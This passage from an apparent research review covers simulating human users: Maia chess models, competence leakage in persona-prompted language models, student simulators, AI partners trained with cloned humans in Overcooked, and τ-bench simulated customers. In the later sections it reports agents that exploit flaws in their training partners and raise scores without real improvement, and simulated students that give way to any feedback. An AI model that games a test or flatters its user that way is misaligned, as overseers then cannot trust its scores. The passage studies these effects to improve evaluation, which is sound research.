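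Allie also imitates how long people think and when they resign. Its predicted thinking times correlated with people's at 0.697, though they tended to be too short. It would have resigned in 86.4% of the positions where people resigned and 0.1% of those where they played on. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a simulated user to give up when a real one would, but chess players resign in positions that are plainly lost, whereas a frustrated beginner may abandon a spreadsheet when the task is nearly finished.

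Monroe and colleagues measured how accurately Maia-3 predicts moves but not its results against people, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that it would be better calibrated than Allie. It does predict strong players particularly well for a model without search. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tested how much search could add by giving a second model Maia-3's 16 most likely moves and Stockfish's evaluations of them. This reduced prediction error by less than 1% for players rated 2,500 to 2,800, but by 21.9% for players rated above 3,000.

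Carlson also found that in the unfiltered games of players rated above 3,000, between 76% and 98% of the moves came from openly declared bots or from accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Games at club level had essentially no such moves. A model trained on the unfiltered top-rated games would mostly learn how machines play. Other attempts at skill conditioning could have the same problem. If a company uses its own logs to simulate expert users, it should check that the most efficient "experts" are not automated scripts.

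### Go players and individuals

The approach also works in the board game Go. The Go program KataGo has a network that predicts human moves given the player's strength and the historical era. Carlson found that search improved predictions of expert Go players' moves, much as it did in chess.

Developers can also model one person instead of a whole skill level. Carlson describes earlier work that trained Maia further on individual players' games, which raised move-matching accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points. This required at least 5,000 games per player and was ineffective with about 1,000. A later system, Maia4All, needs only about 20 games because it starts from players who resemble the new one. Carlson's own model represents each player's style with 32 numbers, which improved accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points among players rated above 3,000. The benefit of using a person's past games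 may therefore depend on how well skill level already predicts their moves.

### What a low setting changes inside the model

When Maia-2 blunders at a low skill setting, it may not have detected the danger on the board, or it may have detected the danger and played the bad move anyway. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested these two explanations.

Researchers defined 172 facts about a chess position that a computer can check, such as whether an opponent's knight is attacking two valuable pieces. For each fact, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the fact from the network's internal activity. They used equal numbers of positions with and without the fact, so guessing would be right half the time. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy barely changed across the 11 skill settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were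 still about 93% accurate when tested at the lowest.

The information is therefore present at every setting, but a probe can't show whether it is useful for choosing a move. Jiao and colleagues tested this on positions where Maia-2 blundered at the lowest setting but chose the best move at some higher one. For each of 71 facts with enough such positions, they retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's internal activity into a choice of move. On new positions, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8% in the lowest skill band, but only from 89.4% to 91.2% in the highest.

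The retraining used best moves as the correct answers, so the new output layers might simply have learned to play better chess. Two tests make this less likely. An output layer retrained for one fact usually did worse than the original on positions involving other facts. And when Jiao and colleagues retrained the layers using only the network's activity at the highest setting, the share of best moves at the lowest setting still reached 80.0%. So even when the network blundered, it already had much of what it needed to find the best move.

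They also changed the network's internal activity without retraining it. Strengthening the features most closely linked to the relevant fact raised the share of best moves in the lowest band to 42.7%. Strengthening random features raised it to only 16.3%.

Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 could already solve at its highest setting, so a new output layer might not find 82.8% of best moves in ordinary games. The stable probe results are also less surprising than they seem, because the first part of Maia-2 analyses the board before it receives any rating. That analysis is identical at every setting, and later layers can pass much of it along.

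The 172 facts also cover only the current position, not planning several moves ahead or judging who is winning. Tang and colleagues probed Maia-2 two years earlier and found that Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was easier to read from the network at higher settings, while simple facts, such as whether a player still had both bishops, were equally easy to read at every setting. A low setting may therefore weaken the network's judgement of a position while leaving the basic facts intact.

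Maia-2 can still be a good predictor of novices' moves despite this, since real novices also notice that a piece is under attack and then play something else. If a test needs only realistic moves in a given position, the model doesn't have to make mistakes for the same reasons people do.

It matters much more if the stand-in has to react to advice. Suppose a chess tutor warns an 1,100-rated player that the opponent is threatening a knight fork. Some novices won't know what a fork is, some will understand the warning but choose a defence that doesn't work, and some will find the right move. The tutor's developers want to know how many fall into each group.

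Maia-2 can't be used to test how much a tutor's warnings would help a novice, because its only inputs are the position and the two ratings. The developers would have to add an input for advice and train the model to use it. But *Playing Dumb* found that the network already registers the fork at its lowest setting, and that a small amount of retraining turned most of its blunders into best moves. A model with these abilities might learn to use every warning almost perfectly. Its play would then improve far more than a real novice's, and the test would overstate the tutor's value.

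The experiment doesn't prove that this would happen. Jiao and colleagues trained the output layers to find the best move, whereas the tutor's developers could train on the moves novices made after a warning. They couldn't get this data from Lichess's records of ordinary games, because nobody was advising the players. The developers would need to give real novices the same warnings and record their moves with and without the warnings.

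Jiao and colleagues also stress that they studied one chess model and that language models may work differently. Maia-2 learned its low skill settings from the recorded moves of weak players, whereas a language model with a persona prompt usually has only an instruction to act like a beginner. Competence leakage is therefore a more immediate concern for prompted language models.

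## Can a language model act less able than it is?

Researchers can prompt a language model to take on a beginner's persona, but the model can still do most of what a beginner can't.

### The competence paradox

Developers train a language model to be as capable as possible, then ask it to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues call this conflict the competence paradox in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026). The model can't unlearn a method it knows, so its expert knowledge still shapes its answers when it plays a novice. As a result, its mistakes may be small departures from expert reasoning, whereas a real novice often follows a wrong method consistently.

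A model can have knowledge that a person lacks and still simulate that person well. Maia-2, for example, predicts weak players' moves well despite having much of what it needs to find better ones. The simulation goes wrong when the model uses the knowledge that the person lacks.

Yuan and colleagues want developers to write an "epistemic state specification" for a simulated learner. It describes the concepts, methods and resources the learner can use, the misconceptions or gaps that cause its errors, and how any of this changes with teaching. For the spreadsheet company's beginner, it might state that the person can enter numbers and add up a column with a toolbar button, but believes that a total stays fixed when the numbers change, until someone shows them otherwise.

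Evaluators can check a simulation against such a statement. The simulated beginner should make this mistake wherever it applies, including in reworded tasks and late in a conversation, and should otherwise perform at the expected level. The simulation fails if the beginner is surprised by a changed total in one task but relies on automatic updating in the next. Yuan and colleagues grade specifications from E0, which states no limits (for example, "Act like a beginner"), to E4, where developers have fitted the learner's knowledge and progress to records of real learners. A more detailed specification defines what the model should hide, but it can't guarantee that the model will hide it.

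### Asking for a weak student

Simply telling a model to answer as a weak student hardly lowers its accuracy on exam questions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, told 21 models to answer medical, English reading and college admission questions as weak, average or strong students. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 got 94.6% of the medical questions right with no role and 93.9% as a weak student, while GPT-4.1 did slightly better as a weak student than with no role. The prompts deliberately contained little detail about what a weak student is like, so more detailed prompts might have had more effect.

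In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Krisztian Balog and Arild Michel Bakken compared simulated pupils with real ones. They used 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 to questions about short texts they had read. They split the pupils by school class into two halves, then used one half as the target for the simulations and the other to measure how closely real pupils match each other.

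Six language models then took the same tests. The prompt described a typical fifth-grader of 10 or 11 and mentioned that the student might not always answer correctly. The pupils in the target half got 68.7% of their questions right, and the models got between 95.6% and 98.5%. Translating the prompt into Norwegian made almost no difference for the two models Balog and Bakken tried it on.

They also compared how scores varied from pupil to pupil, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose someone picks a pupil at random from an equal mix of real and simulated pupils and sees only that pupil's score. The divergence measures how much information the score gives about which group the pupil came from. It is 0 if the score gives no information and 1 if the score always identifies the group. The divergence between the two halves of real pupils was 0.006. The divergence from the real pupils was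 0.634 to 0.773 for the prompted models and 0.518 for random guessing.

Random guessing came closer than any of the models because guessers' scores vary a lot and overlap with those of weaker pupils, while the models' scores bunch near 100%. Guessing still isn't a good simulation, because its average accuracy was 37.8%, slightly further from the pupils' average than the models' averages were.

### Taking the text away

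Balog and Bakken's remedy copies a limit on human memory. Psychologists estimate that adults can hold about four separate items in mind at once, and children of this age no more than that. The memory-limited simulator works in three steps:

1. The model reads the text and writes down a few facts from it, without answering any questions.
2. The program removes the text.
3. The model answers using only the facts it wrote down.

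In the "single-pass" version, the model notes four facts and uses them for every question about the text. In the "targeted" version, it sees each question first and notes two facts that seem relevant. The table gives the range across the six models. Its last column is the correlation between how hard each question was for the simulated pupils and how hard it was for the real ones.

| | Gap in average accuracy | Divergence | Correlation in question difficulty |
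|---|---|---|---|
| Other half of real pupils | 2.6 points | 0.006 | 0.895 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 points | 0.518 | 0.409 |
| Prompt only | 26.9–29.8 points | 0.634–0.773 | 0.241–0.326 |
| Memory limit, single-pass | 3.1–12.9 points | 0.086–0.188 | 0.224–0.377 |
| Memory limit, targeted | 22.6–28.1 points | 0.418–0.668 | 0.285–0.455 |

The best result came from Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, a small model. Single-pass reading cut its divergence from 0.713 to 0.086, closing about 89% of the gap to the real pupils' 0.006. In the last column, however, the single-pass simulators were worse than random guessing at matching which questions pupils found hard. Guessing probably scores well here because questions that require ticking several boxes are hard both to guess and for pupils to answer.

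Most of the improvement in the spread of scores comes from making roughly the right number of mistakes, which makes the success look even smaller. In a control experiment, Balog and Bakken took the answers of two prompted models and randomly changed right ones to wrong until the average score matched the pupils'. The divergences were 0.102 and 0.093, compared with 0.093 and 0.086 for the same models with single-pass memory.

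The memory limit does have two advantages over random errors. Balog and Bakken set it from psychological research, so they came close to the right level without using any pupils' answers. Its mistakes also fell more often on questions pupils found hard, with a rank correlation of about 0.30, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 for the random errors. It mattered little which facts the model kept, since choosing them at random from a longer list of important ones worked about as well.

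A more exact prompt specified a below-average reader who gets 65–70% of questions right. It had almost no effect on Llama-3.3-70B. With the same prompt, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite came within 7.3 points of the pupils' average and matched the difficulty of questions slightly better than with single-pass memory (0.340 against 0.304). A developer who already knows the target score might therefore get a comparable result from a one-sentence prompt, but only with some models.

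A memory limit suits a reading test because the program can remove the text that contains the answers. If the spreadsheet company hides its user manual from a simulated beginner, the model still has what it learned about spreadsheets in training.

### How often people err and which errors they make

Random errors can produce the right score because a score counts mistakes without recording what they were. Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. Two simulators take the same short test:

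| Problem | Right answer | Pupil | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 − 25 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 57 − 34 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 24 |
| 52 − 38 | 14 | 26 | 26 | 14 |
| 81 − 47 | 34 | 46 | 46 | 33 |

Both simulators get half the problems right, as the pupil does, but Simulator 1 follows the pupil's wrong rule while Simulator 2 makes careless slips. A lesson on borrowing from the next column could raise the pupil's score from two right answers to four. Simulator 1 could show this improvement, but Simulator 2 would make the lesson look useless because it can already borrow.

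Real learners differ in which skills they lack. In *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling*, Krishnan and Savelka (2026) used a dataset of answers from 4,918 students to mathematics questions to sort students into five groups by which questions they got right. One group could reason about why dividing by a fraction makes a number larger but couldn't work out 2/9 ÷ 3/4. Another could apply formulas but had little sense of how large the results should be.

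A simulation can show which questions are hard without showing which mistakes people make on them. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, difficulty estimates from simulated students separated easy questions from hard ones with a score of 0.77 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A publisher could use such estimates to order questions by difficulty, but a tutor also needs to know which wrong answers students give and why.

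Models' own mistakes often resemble students'. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) found that when models got multiple-choice questions wrong, the smallest model picked the students' most common wrong answer 51.6% of the time and the largest 59.3%. Choosing randomly among the three wrong options would give 33%. A model too weak to answer the questions may therefore make some realistic mistakes without pretending to be less able, though its weaknesses won't necessarily match those of the intended users.

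### Competence leakage in conversation

The pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger is Raphael, one of the simulated children that Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, has built for teachers to practise with. He thinks that 325 − 74 is 351. His profile lists what he can do, what he gets wrong and how he should reply if a teacher tries to correct him, so it is close to the specification that Yuan and colleagues recommend.

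In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) distinguish two forms of competence leakage, in which these simulated children break their profiles. In knowledge leakage, the child uses knowledge or a method it shouldn't have. When a teacher asked how many apples would be left after taking 30 from 325, Raphael should have reached 315, but the model gave the correct answer, 295. In metacognition leakage, the child notices or gives up a misconception that it should keep. Raphael once explained that he had gone wrong by always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one, which he isn't supposed to realise.

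The study covers 3,339 replies in 130 conversations between teachers and simulated children. Human annotators marked 488 replies that broke a child's profile. Four language models sorted these violations by type, and the researchers classified the 22% of cases on which fewer than three models agreed. Knowledge leakage made up 66.9% of violations in the subtraction task, 55.4% in a science task and 36.5% in an addition task for younger children. Metacognition leakage made up another 7.7% to 12.4%. In the addition task, more than half of the violations were of other kinds, such as failing at something the child had mastered.

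These figures don't measure how often simulated children leak in general, because Xu and colleagues chose conversations that each contained at least one violation. To find out when leakage recurs, they took leaks from the subtraction and science tasks and asked several models the teacher's question again, in four contexts. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat, the model used in the original conversations, broke the profile again.

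| Context | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| Earlier conversation included in the instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| Earlier conversation replayed turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| Conversation generated again from the start | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Unsurprisingly, this model often leaked again in the conversations where it had leaked before. But most of the other models followed a similar pattern, and four of the five set-ups did best when they saw the question alone. A company that checks its simulated beginner with a quiz may therefore underestimate how much the beginner leaks during a real session. A simulated overseer could also leak, and might catch an error that the person it represents would miss.

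More capable models generally leaked less, which seems to contradict Balog and Bakken's results. This may be because Raphael's profile gives the model an exact procedure, while "a typical 10–11 year old" does not, and stronger models tend to be better at following detailed instructions. If this explanation is right, it supports the case for specifying misconceptions. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce leakage. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly less when it saw the question alone, but more when it had the conversation.

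### Learning from the wrong advice

A simulated learner should sometimes improve, since the purpose of many tests is to find out whether help works. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether simulated students improve for the right reason. They gave each one a wrong answer to defend, followed by one of three kinds of feedback: advice on the misconception behind the answer, advice on a different misconception, or just the news that the answer was wrong. Their score is

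selective flip score = F_T − (F_M + F_G) / 2

where F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of students who switch to the right answer after targeted, mismatched and generic feedback. On arithmetic problems, the largest of the seven models switched 96% of the time after targeted advice, 94% after mismatched advice and 93% after learning only that it was wrong. Its score was about 0.02. An assistant that gave irrelevant help would look almost as good to this model as one that gave the right help.

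The test was hard because Do and colleagues told the models which wrong answer they had given but not which misconception had led to it. The study also had no real students for comparison. Some real students correct a mistake after hearing only that it is wrong, so an accurate simulation wouldn't necessarily score close to 1.

### Training on what students did

Optimists can accept these failures but argue that prompting is the wrong method. Models trained on records of human behaviour, as the Maia models were, might learn to be weak in the way people are. The evidence supports this view for how often students err and, to a lesser degree, for which errors they make.

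Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, trained simulated students towards the ability scale of item response theory:

1. Estimate each real student's ability and each question's difficulty from real answers.
2. Fine-tune a model to produce those answers when the prompt contains the question and the student's ability.
3. Pair each real answer with another answer to the same question whose score would be less likely for a student of that ability, and train the model to prefer the first.

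They then measured the rank correlation between the ability stated in the prompt and the score of the model's answer. On reading questions, the correlation was 0.02 with a prompt alone, 0.52 after fine-tuning and 0.77 after the third step. On programming problems, it was −0.01, 0.22 and 0.56. The base model had only 3 billion parameters, so the prompted version was easy to beat. But the much larger models that Li and colleagues tested also hardly responded to their assigned ability level.

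The third step rewards an answer for having a likely score, so it mainly teaches the model how often to fail. On the reading questions, the model's answers resembled real ones slightly less after this step than after ordinary fine-tuning. *KASER* (2026) goes further by also rewarding simulated programming students for writing code with the same errors as the real students' code.

Developers without student records can generate mistakes instead. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PS²*, fine-tuned a weaker model on wrong solutions that another language model had written, covering both misunderstood concepts and badly executed steps. They then blend it with a strong model. If z_strong and z_weak are the scores that the two models give each possible next word, the blend uses

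z = p × z_strong + (1 − p) × z_weak

Raising p makes the simulated student more able. To represent students with a known test score, developers try many values of p on the same questions and keep the one whose score comes closest. This method controls the error rate finely, needs no student answers for training, and produces mistakes that are more coherent than random noise. But the mistakes are one language model's predictions of what students get wrong, and matching a test score can't show whether real students make them.

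Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the most ambitious attempt in *StudentSim*, which models individual students. They first trained a small model on the pooled records of many students in a subject, then trained a separate copy on each student's own records. They compared these copies with GPT-5.4 prompted with a description of the student. Agreement with the student meant playing the same move in chess, making errors of similar types and at a similar rate in English essays, and choosing the same answer in mathematics.

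| Subject | Pooled records | Records per student | Agreement, GPT-5.4 | Agreement, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 100,000 from 100 players | 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| English writing | 7,800 from 200 learners | 73 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Mathematics | 23,400 from 200 students | 153 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The large gain is in chess, where Maia-2 scored 0.45 and GPT-5.4 is a weak baseline. In mathematics, the individual models gained less than three percentage points over prompting.

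StudentSim can also take a tutor's advice as input, which Maia-2 cannot. After advice, the chess versions switched to the recommended move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. This measures whether the simulated student reaches the right answer, which Yang and colleagues count as success, but not whether the real student would have reached it. A simulator that accepted every correction would get a perfect score. In chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the advice, so there were no reactions from real students to compare with.

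A simulator like this may still be useful for training. Yang and colleagues used their pooled chess model as the student and rewarded a tutor for advice that improved the student's next move. Chess players judged 90.5% of this tutor's explanations free of misleading errors, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. But the first tutor was also rewarded for its teaching style and for describing the board correctly, so we can't tell from the players' ratings how much of the gain came from a more realistic student.

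### The records that training needs

Training towards item-response ability requires many people to answer the same questions. For reading, Scarlatos and colleagues had about 85,000 answers from 63,000 students to 49 questions, and a trained person scored each answer. For programming, they used only 10,834 first attempts by 246 students, which automatic tests scored. Schools and exam boards routinely collect records like these, but a software company would first have to test its users' skill.

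Records of answers can teach a model where beginners go wrong, but a test of an assistant also depends on how beginners respond to help. Do and colleagues tried to train this response directly, and their gains in the selective flip score ranged from 0.090 to 0.555. They generated the training examples by instructing a language model to change its answer after targeted advice and to hold firm or express confusion after the other two kinds, so the simulated students learned a rule about how students ought to react.

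To learn how its own users react to the assistant's advice, the spreadsheet company would have to record beginners before and after they receive it, and keep the sessions in which they misunderstood or ignored it.

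## What happens when AI partners are tuned against a model of a weaker player?

Developers can use a simulated beginner to test an assistant, to choose among versions of the assistant, or to train it to get better results with the beginner. Researchers have tried these last two uses in chess and in a cooperative cooking game.

### Strong engines with a weak teammate

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) paired strong chess engines with Maia 1100, the Maia network that learned from 1,100-rated players, in two team versions of chess. In "stochastic tag team", a coin flip before each move decides whether the strong engine or Maia plays it, and the two can't consult. In "hand and brain", the strong engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chooses a move with it. The opposing team pairs Leela, an open-source engine stronger than any human,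 with another copy of Maia 1100.

Leela chooses moves as if it will play the rest of the game itself, so it may leave Maia in a position whose only good continuation Maia won't find. Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of engine that take Maia into account:

- The tree engine searches through possible continuations, but uses only Maia's network to suggest moves and judge positions.
- The expector calculates the average chance of winning after each option. In tag team, it averages over who might play the next two moves. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
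- The attuned engine is Leela after further training on games between teams of Leela and Maia.

The table shows each engine's share of the points.

| Engine | Tag team, against Leela's team | Hand and brain, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess, against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | about 56% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | about 55% | 4.5–12.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

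All three adapted engines were better partners than Leela, although they lost most of their ordinary games against it. Being weaker doesn't explain their success, because Maia did very badly when it took the strong engine's place.

Much of the gain came from setting traps for the opposing team's Maia. In tag team, a version of the expector that only set traps scored 62.5%, while one that only helped its own teammate scored 57.0%. In hand and brain, the tree engine scored highest even though its piece choices led its own Maia to play slightly worse moves than Maia would have chosen alone. A spreadsheet assistant has no opposing beginner to trap, so the 57.0% is a better guide to how much adapting to a teammate helps.

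No people took part. Hamade and colleagues left tests with human players to later work, and their expector had an exact copy of its teammate to plan with. They did examine what happens in tag team when the weak players on both sides differ from the model that the expector uses:

| Weak players in the test | Expector's score |
|---|---|
| Maia 1100, the same as its model | 66.5% |
| Maia 1900, with Maia 1100 as its model | 53.0% |
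| Models of 23 individual players, with the nearest Maia as its model | 53.3% (median) |
| Stockfish weakened to Maia 1100's level, with Maia 1100 as its model | 44.0% |

The weakened Stockfish was about as strong as Maia 1100 but played very differently. With it as a teammate, the expector did worse than Leela, which does not adjust to its teammate. A stand-in with the right skill level can still lead developers to build a worse partner. The models of individual players provide the closest evidence about people, and with them the expector's score fell from 16.5 points above even to about 3. Real players probably differ from Maia more than these models do, because the models are versions of Maia. The experiments show that playing well and being a good partner are different abilities, but they do not show that people would do better with the adapted engines.

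### A few recorded games as the test partner

Research on human partners has mostly used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. They put three onions in a pot, wait, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced this version and a way of testing AI partners without recruiting people each time:

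1. Record pairs of people playing, with about 16 games for each kitchen layout.
2. Split the games into two sets and train an imitation model, or "cloned partner", on each.
3. Train the AI agent to score well with one cloned partner.
4. Test it with the other, which it has never met.

Carroll and colleagues also trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the test partner. Its lead over an agent trained with a different partner shows how much that agent loses because its training partner was an inaccurate model of the test partner. Agents trained only with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies but far worse with the test partner. Training with a cloned partner improved scores with the test partner a great deal. The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker.

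Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) still used these recordings in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They put about 70% of the games into the training set, which left five games for the test partner in every layout but one, which had three. Five games involve at most ten people, so a test partner can't represent much of the variety among players.

These cloned partners have no skill setting either. To get partners of different abilities, researchers often save copies of an agent early, midway and late in its training. Zhang and colleagues found a loose connection between these stages and human experience, though a half-trained agent may be nothing like a human novice. They trained a classifier to tell from their agent's internal activity which kind of partner the agent was playing with. When they applied the classifier to games with people, the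 people it labelled "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average.

### Do cloned partners and people agree?

Three other papers also tested agents with both cloned partners and people: *PECAN* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), and *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025). Each introduced a new training method and compared it with older ones.

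| Study | People | New agent with a cloned partner | New agent with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | 15 | First | First |
| Liang and colleagues | 80 | Level with an agent trained on a clone | Far ahead of that agent on one layout, no clear difference on the other |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40 | Clearly first on both layouts | No clear lead on one layout, 38% ahead of the previous best on the other |
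| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | First | First |

The new agent never came first with the cloned partners when it came clearly behind with people. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers are less likely to publish a new method that loses. Lou and colleagues also tested only two agents with their 15 players and took the human results for the other agents from an earlier study.

The most serious failure is in Liang and colleagues' study of GAMMA, a method that learns to generate many kinds of partner. Its best version uses human games to favour the more human-like ones. When paired with a cloned partner new to both agents, this version scored about the same as an agent trained with a different clone. With people, it scored 91.1 on one layout, while the clone-trained agent scored 53.5. On the other layout, the scores were 93.1 and 85.3, but the difference was not statistically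 significant. Liang and colleagues had warned that agents trained against a human model can easily exploit this kind of test, and they relied on people to judge such agents.

Results with people can conflict too. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) found that agents trained only with other agents did better with new people than agents trained with a clone. When Liang and colleagues compared the same two methods, the clone-trained agent did better, by 53.5 to 26.2 on one layout and 85.3 to 34.4 on the other.

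People also learn as they play, which a cloned partner doesn't do. About half of the participants in the GAMMA study called themselves novices at Overcooked, and scores rose from round to round. People can also make up for a poor partner by doing the work themselves, which narrows the gap in scores between good and bad agents. The researchers therefore also asked participants to rate each agent.

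### Choosing the best of 20

Suppose the spreadsheet company has 20 versions of its assistant and picks the one that does best with simulated beginners. Each version's score is

score = true quality + error

where true quality is how well the version works with real beginners. Suppose that quality and error are independent, follow normal distributions and vary equally. If the standard deviation of true quality is 1, the standard deviation of the scores is √2, or about 1.41.

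The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winner's score is on average about 1.87 × 1.41, or 2.6, above the mean. Half of the variance in scores comes from error, so on average half of the winner's lead does too, and its true quality is about 1.3 above the mean.

Choosing this way is still worthwhile, because a version picked at random would be average. The truly best of the 20 would be about 1.9 above average. With 1,000 versions, the winner would appear to be 4.6 above average and really be 2.3 above. The company would overestimate it by more than with 20 versions but would have a better assistant. But if the simulation gives a few bad versions enormously inflated scores, the company will tend to pick one of those.

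### Why training is riskier than choosing

In the example, the company built its 20 versions before the simulated beginners scored them, so a version could benefit from the simulation's errors only by luck. Training against the simulation changes an assistant step by step to raise its score, which it can do by exploiting those errors as well as by really improving. Agents in the GAMMA study trained for 100 to 150 million steps of play, which gave them many chances to find a flaw that 20 independently built versions would all have missed. Training can also make the assistant worse for real users while its score keeps rising.

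Suppose a cloned cook always steps aside when someone blocks its way. An agent that trains with it could learn to walk straight ahead, and then get stuck whenever a person also walks straight ahead.

Something similar happened in chess. The attuned engine for hand and brain, adapted to Maia 1100, scored about 55% with Maia 1100 but 37.5% with Maia 1900 on both teams, well below the 50% that Leela would have scored in its place. Hamade and colleagues suggest that engines adapted to the weaker Maia make inferior moves to exploit its mistakes, which backfires when the other player doesn't make them. When engines adapted to Maia 1900 played with Maia 1100, they all did better than Leela, scoring 51% to 57%. With Maia 1900, they all did better than Leela except the tree engine for tag team, which drew level. It may therefore be safer to train against a stand-in that is slightly too skilled than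 one that is too weak, although some of this result comes from the engines setting traps for the opposing team.

Training can also fail because the simulated partners leave out something that people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient dish, so the simulated partners all make it. An agent trained with them spoils the plan of a person who prefers to make tomato soup.

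### What held-out models and human tests can repair

Testing an agent with a held-out model can reveal that it has learned to exploit quirks of its training partner. The test won't reveal flaws that both models share, and two clones share many because they learn in the same way from similar players. For instance, the clones that Carroll and colleagues built sometimes repeated the same action endlessly, so the researchers added a rule to get them unstuck. The GAMMA study used a held-out clone, and testing with it failed to expose the weak agent.

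Using different kinds of test helps, because a change in training can improve results on one kind without improving them on another. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, scored agents with 20 held-out partners, half of them clones and half planning programs designed to behave like people. They also tested how agents handled particular situations, such as a partner who stops moving. Agents trained with both kinds of partner scored higher with the held-out partners than agents trained only with clones, probably because the held-out partners were the same mixture. The two groups did about equally well on the situation tests. Starting training games from situations in human games improved results on the situation tests but left scores with the held-out partners unchanged or lower. No trained agent scored above 65% on the situation tests.

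Developers can also make training itself harder to exploit by using many partners. Chaudhary and colleagues search for partners with which their agent has the most room to improve, measured by

regret = partner's score with a copy of itself − partner's score with the agent

When they searched only for low scores, they found partners such as one that stood still in a corner. That partner has no regret, because it also scores nothing when paired with a copy of itself. They also keep the partner generator fixed so that it can't learn to sabotage the agent. But a generator can't produce behaviour that is missing from its training data. In the GAMMA study, one generator learned from agents that never used tomatoes, and the agent trained with it did badly with people in a kitchen where tomatoes mattered.

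The final test should use people who played no part in training or choosing the agent. If the spreadsheet company tests only its winner, it will learn that the assistant is 1.3 above average, not 2.6, but it won't find a better one. If it tests the top five with enough people to measure each accurately, the best of them will be about 1.8 above average, nearly as good as the best of all 20. Testing five helps less when the assistants were trained against the simulated beginners, because all five may exploit the same flaw in the simulation. The company can then only reject them and train again.

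The number of participants matters, since Knott and colleagues found their preliminary tests with people too noisy to be useful. Samples in this field range from 15 players to the 130 students in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023). Zhang and colleagues compared six agents with 73 participants at $11 each, about $800 in total.

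## Do simulated users rate AI assistants as real users do?

A partner in a game only has to choose moves, while the user of an AI assistant has to explain a request, answer questions and judge the result. Much of the research comparing simulated users with real ones uses τ-bench, a popular test of customer-service agents.

### How τ-bench works

A language model plays the customer and follows written instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent has the company's policies and a set of tools for reading and changing its database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. The agent must pass both checks. The original benchmark has 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline.

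In one shop task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size, backlit keyboard with clicky switches, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. A simulated customer who forgets to mention the backlight could make a good agent fail.

The agent's score depends partly on which model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and tried four models as the customer. The agent passed 67.0% of the shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) found a wider range with a much stronger agent, GPT-5.5, on 375 tasks from a later version of the benchmark. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven simulated customers.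 The study ran each task only once with each customer, so chance accounts for some of that range.

To find out which simulated customer gives the most accurate score, researchers need real people to do the same tasks.

### People in the customer's place

Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks and gave the customer's instructions to participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four tasks with the GPT-4o agent. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants and 50.0% with simulated customers.

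Those averages are close, but they hide large errors on particular tasks. The researchers had sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by how often the agent succeeded with simulated customers. They then calculated

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. The two levels with the largest errors for the American participants were these:

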